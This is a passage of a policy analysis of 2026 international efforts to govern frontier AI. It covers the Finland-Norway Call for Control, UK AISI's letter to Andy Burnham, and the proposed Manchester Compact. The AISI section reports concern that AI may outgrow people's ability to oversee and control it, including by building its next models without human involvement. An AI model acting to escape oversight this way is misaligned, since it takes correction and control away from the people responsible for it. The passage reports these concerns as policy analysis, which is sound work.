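A fourth group of critics objects to who takes part. The US-UK tests involved two rich allies, and the Network has only one African member and does not include China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for evaluation tools and methods that are "accessible, usable and sustainable governance resources for more countries and institutions". Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work.

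The report compares 24 countries' readiness to deal with frontier AI. Most did fairly well at setting up institutions but worse at testing, verification and holding companies accountable. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and a warning from the UK is of limited use to a country that has nobody assigned to receive it.

Leaving out China causes a different problem, because an American or British developer that has to pause can argue that its Chinese competitors will carry on. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related point when he said that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

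The best answer to these critics is that agreements with more members usually contain weaker commitments, and that some knowledge is dangerous to share. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) also suggests that the political conditions for joint work were worsening.

But much of what the World Internet Conference proposes does not involve secrets. Countries could report incidents in a common format, make test results comparable and train more evaluators without showing each other unreleased models. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The critics have a strong case for this kind of work, but a weak one for sharing confidential findings. The conference's report leaves out military AI, where the two countries have most reason to distrust each other.

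### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, tried to bring together a more varied group. On 21 September 2026 they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the appeal that Britain did not sign. Its first 22 signatories represent 20 states and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The states include Germany, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

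They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

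The first request is weak because only a law can make testing mandatory, and most of the signatories have no leading developer to regulate. The proposed institution would also be weaker than the one Scholefield and colleagues want. It could convene governments when a model became too capable, but the signatories did not ask for it to have the power to pause development.

The Call is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. Its sponsors also differed on what should come next. Stubb preferred a UN body like the nuclear agency but was open to other forms, so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject because those groups are more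 focused, according to DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye are also in the G20, whose members had endorsed the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier. These four countries had agreed to avoid new regulatory bodies and then asked the UN to explore a new institution. The two texts are compatible if the institution only sets standards, but the fact that governments signed both shows that neither commits them to much.

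### UK AISI's letter and the British plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027, and Andy Burnham plans to use it to pursue the global principles he proposed in his September UN speech, according to Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas*. In the same speech, he announced a new partnership with the United States on using AI to defend critical infrastructure. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an "honest broker".

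The plan became more urgent in late November, after a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers, though investigators had not established who the attackers were. He then asked UK AISI to set out its most serious concerns in a letter, timed for his appearance before a parliamentary committee, according to enikos.gr's retelling of a Politico article.

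UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, dated the letter 29 November. They believe AI may outgrow people's "ability to oversee and control" it unless something changes, though they call themselves "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One reason is that companies now use AI to build their next models, and AI might eventually do this without human involvement. The directors also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

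The Straits Times also attributes to the letter the statement that such self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, this is Burnham's own comment between two quotations, so it should not be attributed to the institute. The letter's timing was political, but the people who wrote it have tested many of the models concerned and were careful about how much they claimed to know.

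On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, for G20 leaders to agree on when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
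- AI serves the public, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the December G20 summit in Miami.

The United States is the most obvious obstacle. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He has shown no sign of changing his mind. Britain itself endorsed the Carolina Principles, though its four guardrails don't strictly conflict with those principles because the guardrails don't require a new regulator.

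Some problems are domestic. Burnham and his staff worked out the four principles over the weekend before the hearing, according to enikos.gr. A Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the parliamentary group on AI said the principles still needed a lot of work, and an MP from Burnham's party thought neither the Chinese nor the US government knew what Britain wanted. The Miami summit was not expected to have a separate session on technology, so detailed negotiations would probably have to wait until 2027.

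British officials are considering a two-stage approach. They would first seek agreement on technical standards, which AI companies could largely supervise themselves, and then attempt a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One senior figure described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". It would let Britain go ahead without every G20 member, but an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

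Even the most ambitious current plan would therefore begin with a small step. Andrew Strait, who led UK AISI's work on societal resilience until August, expects fully developed standards to take years, but Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.
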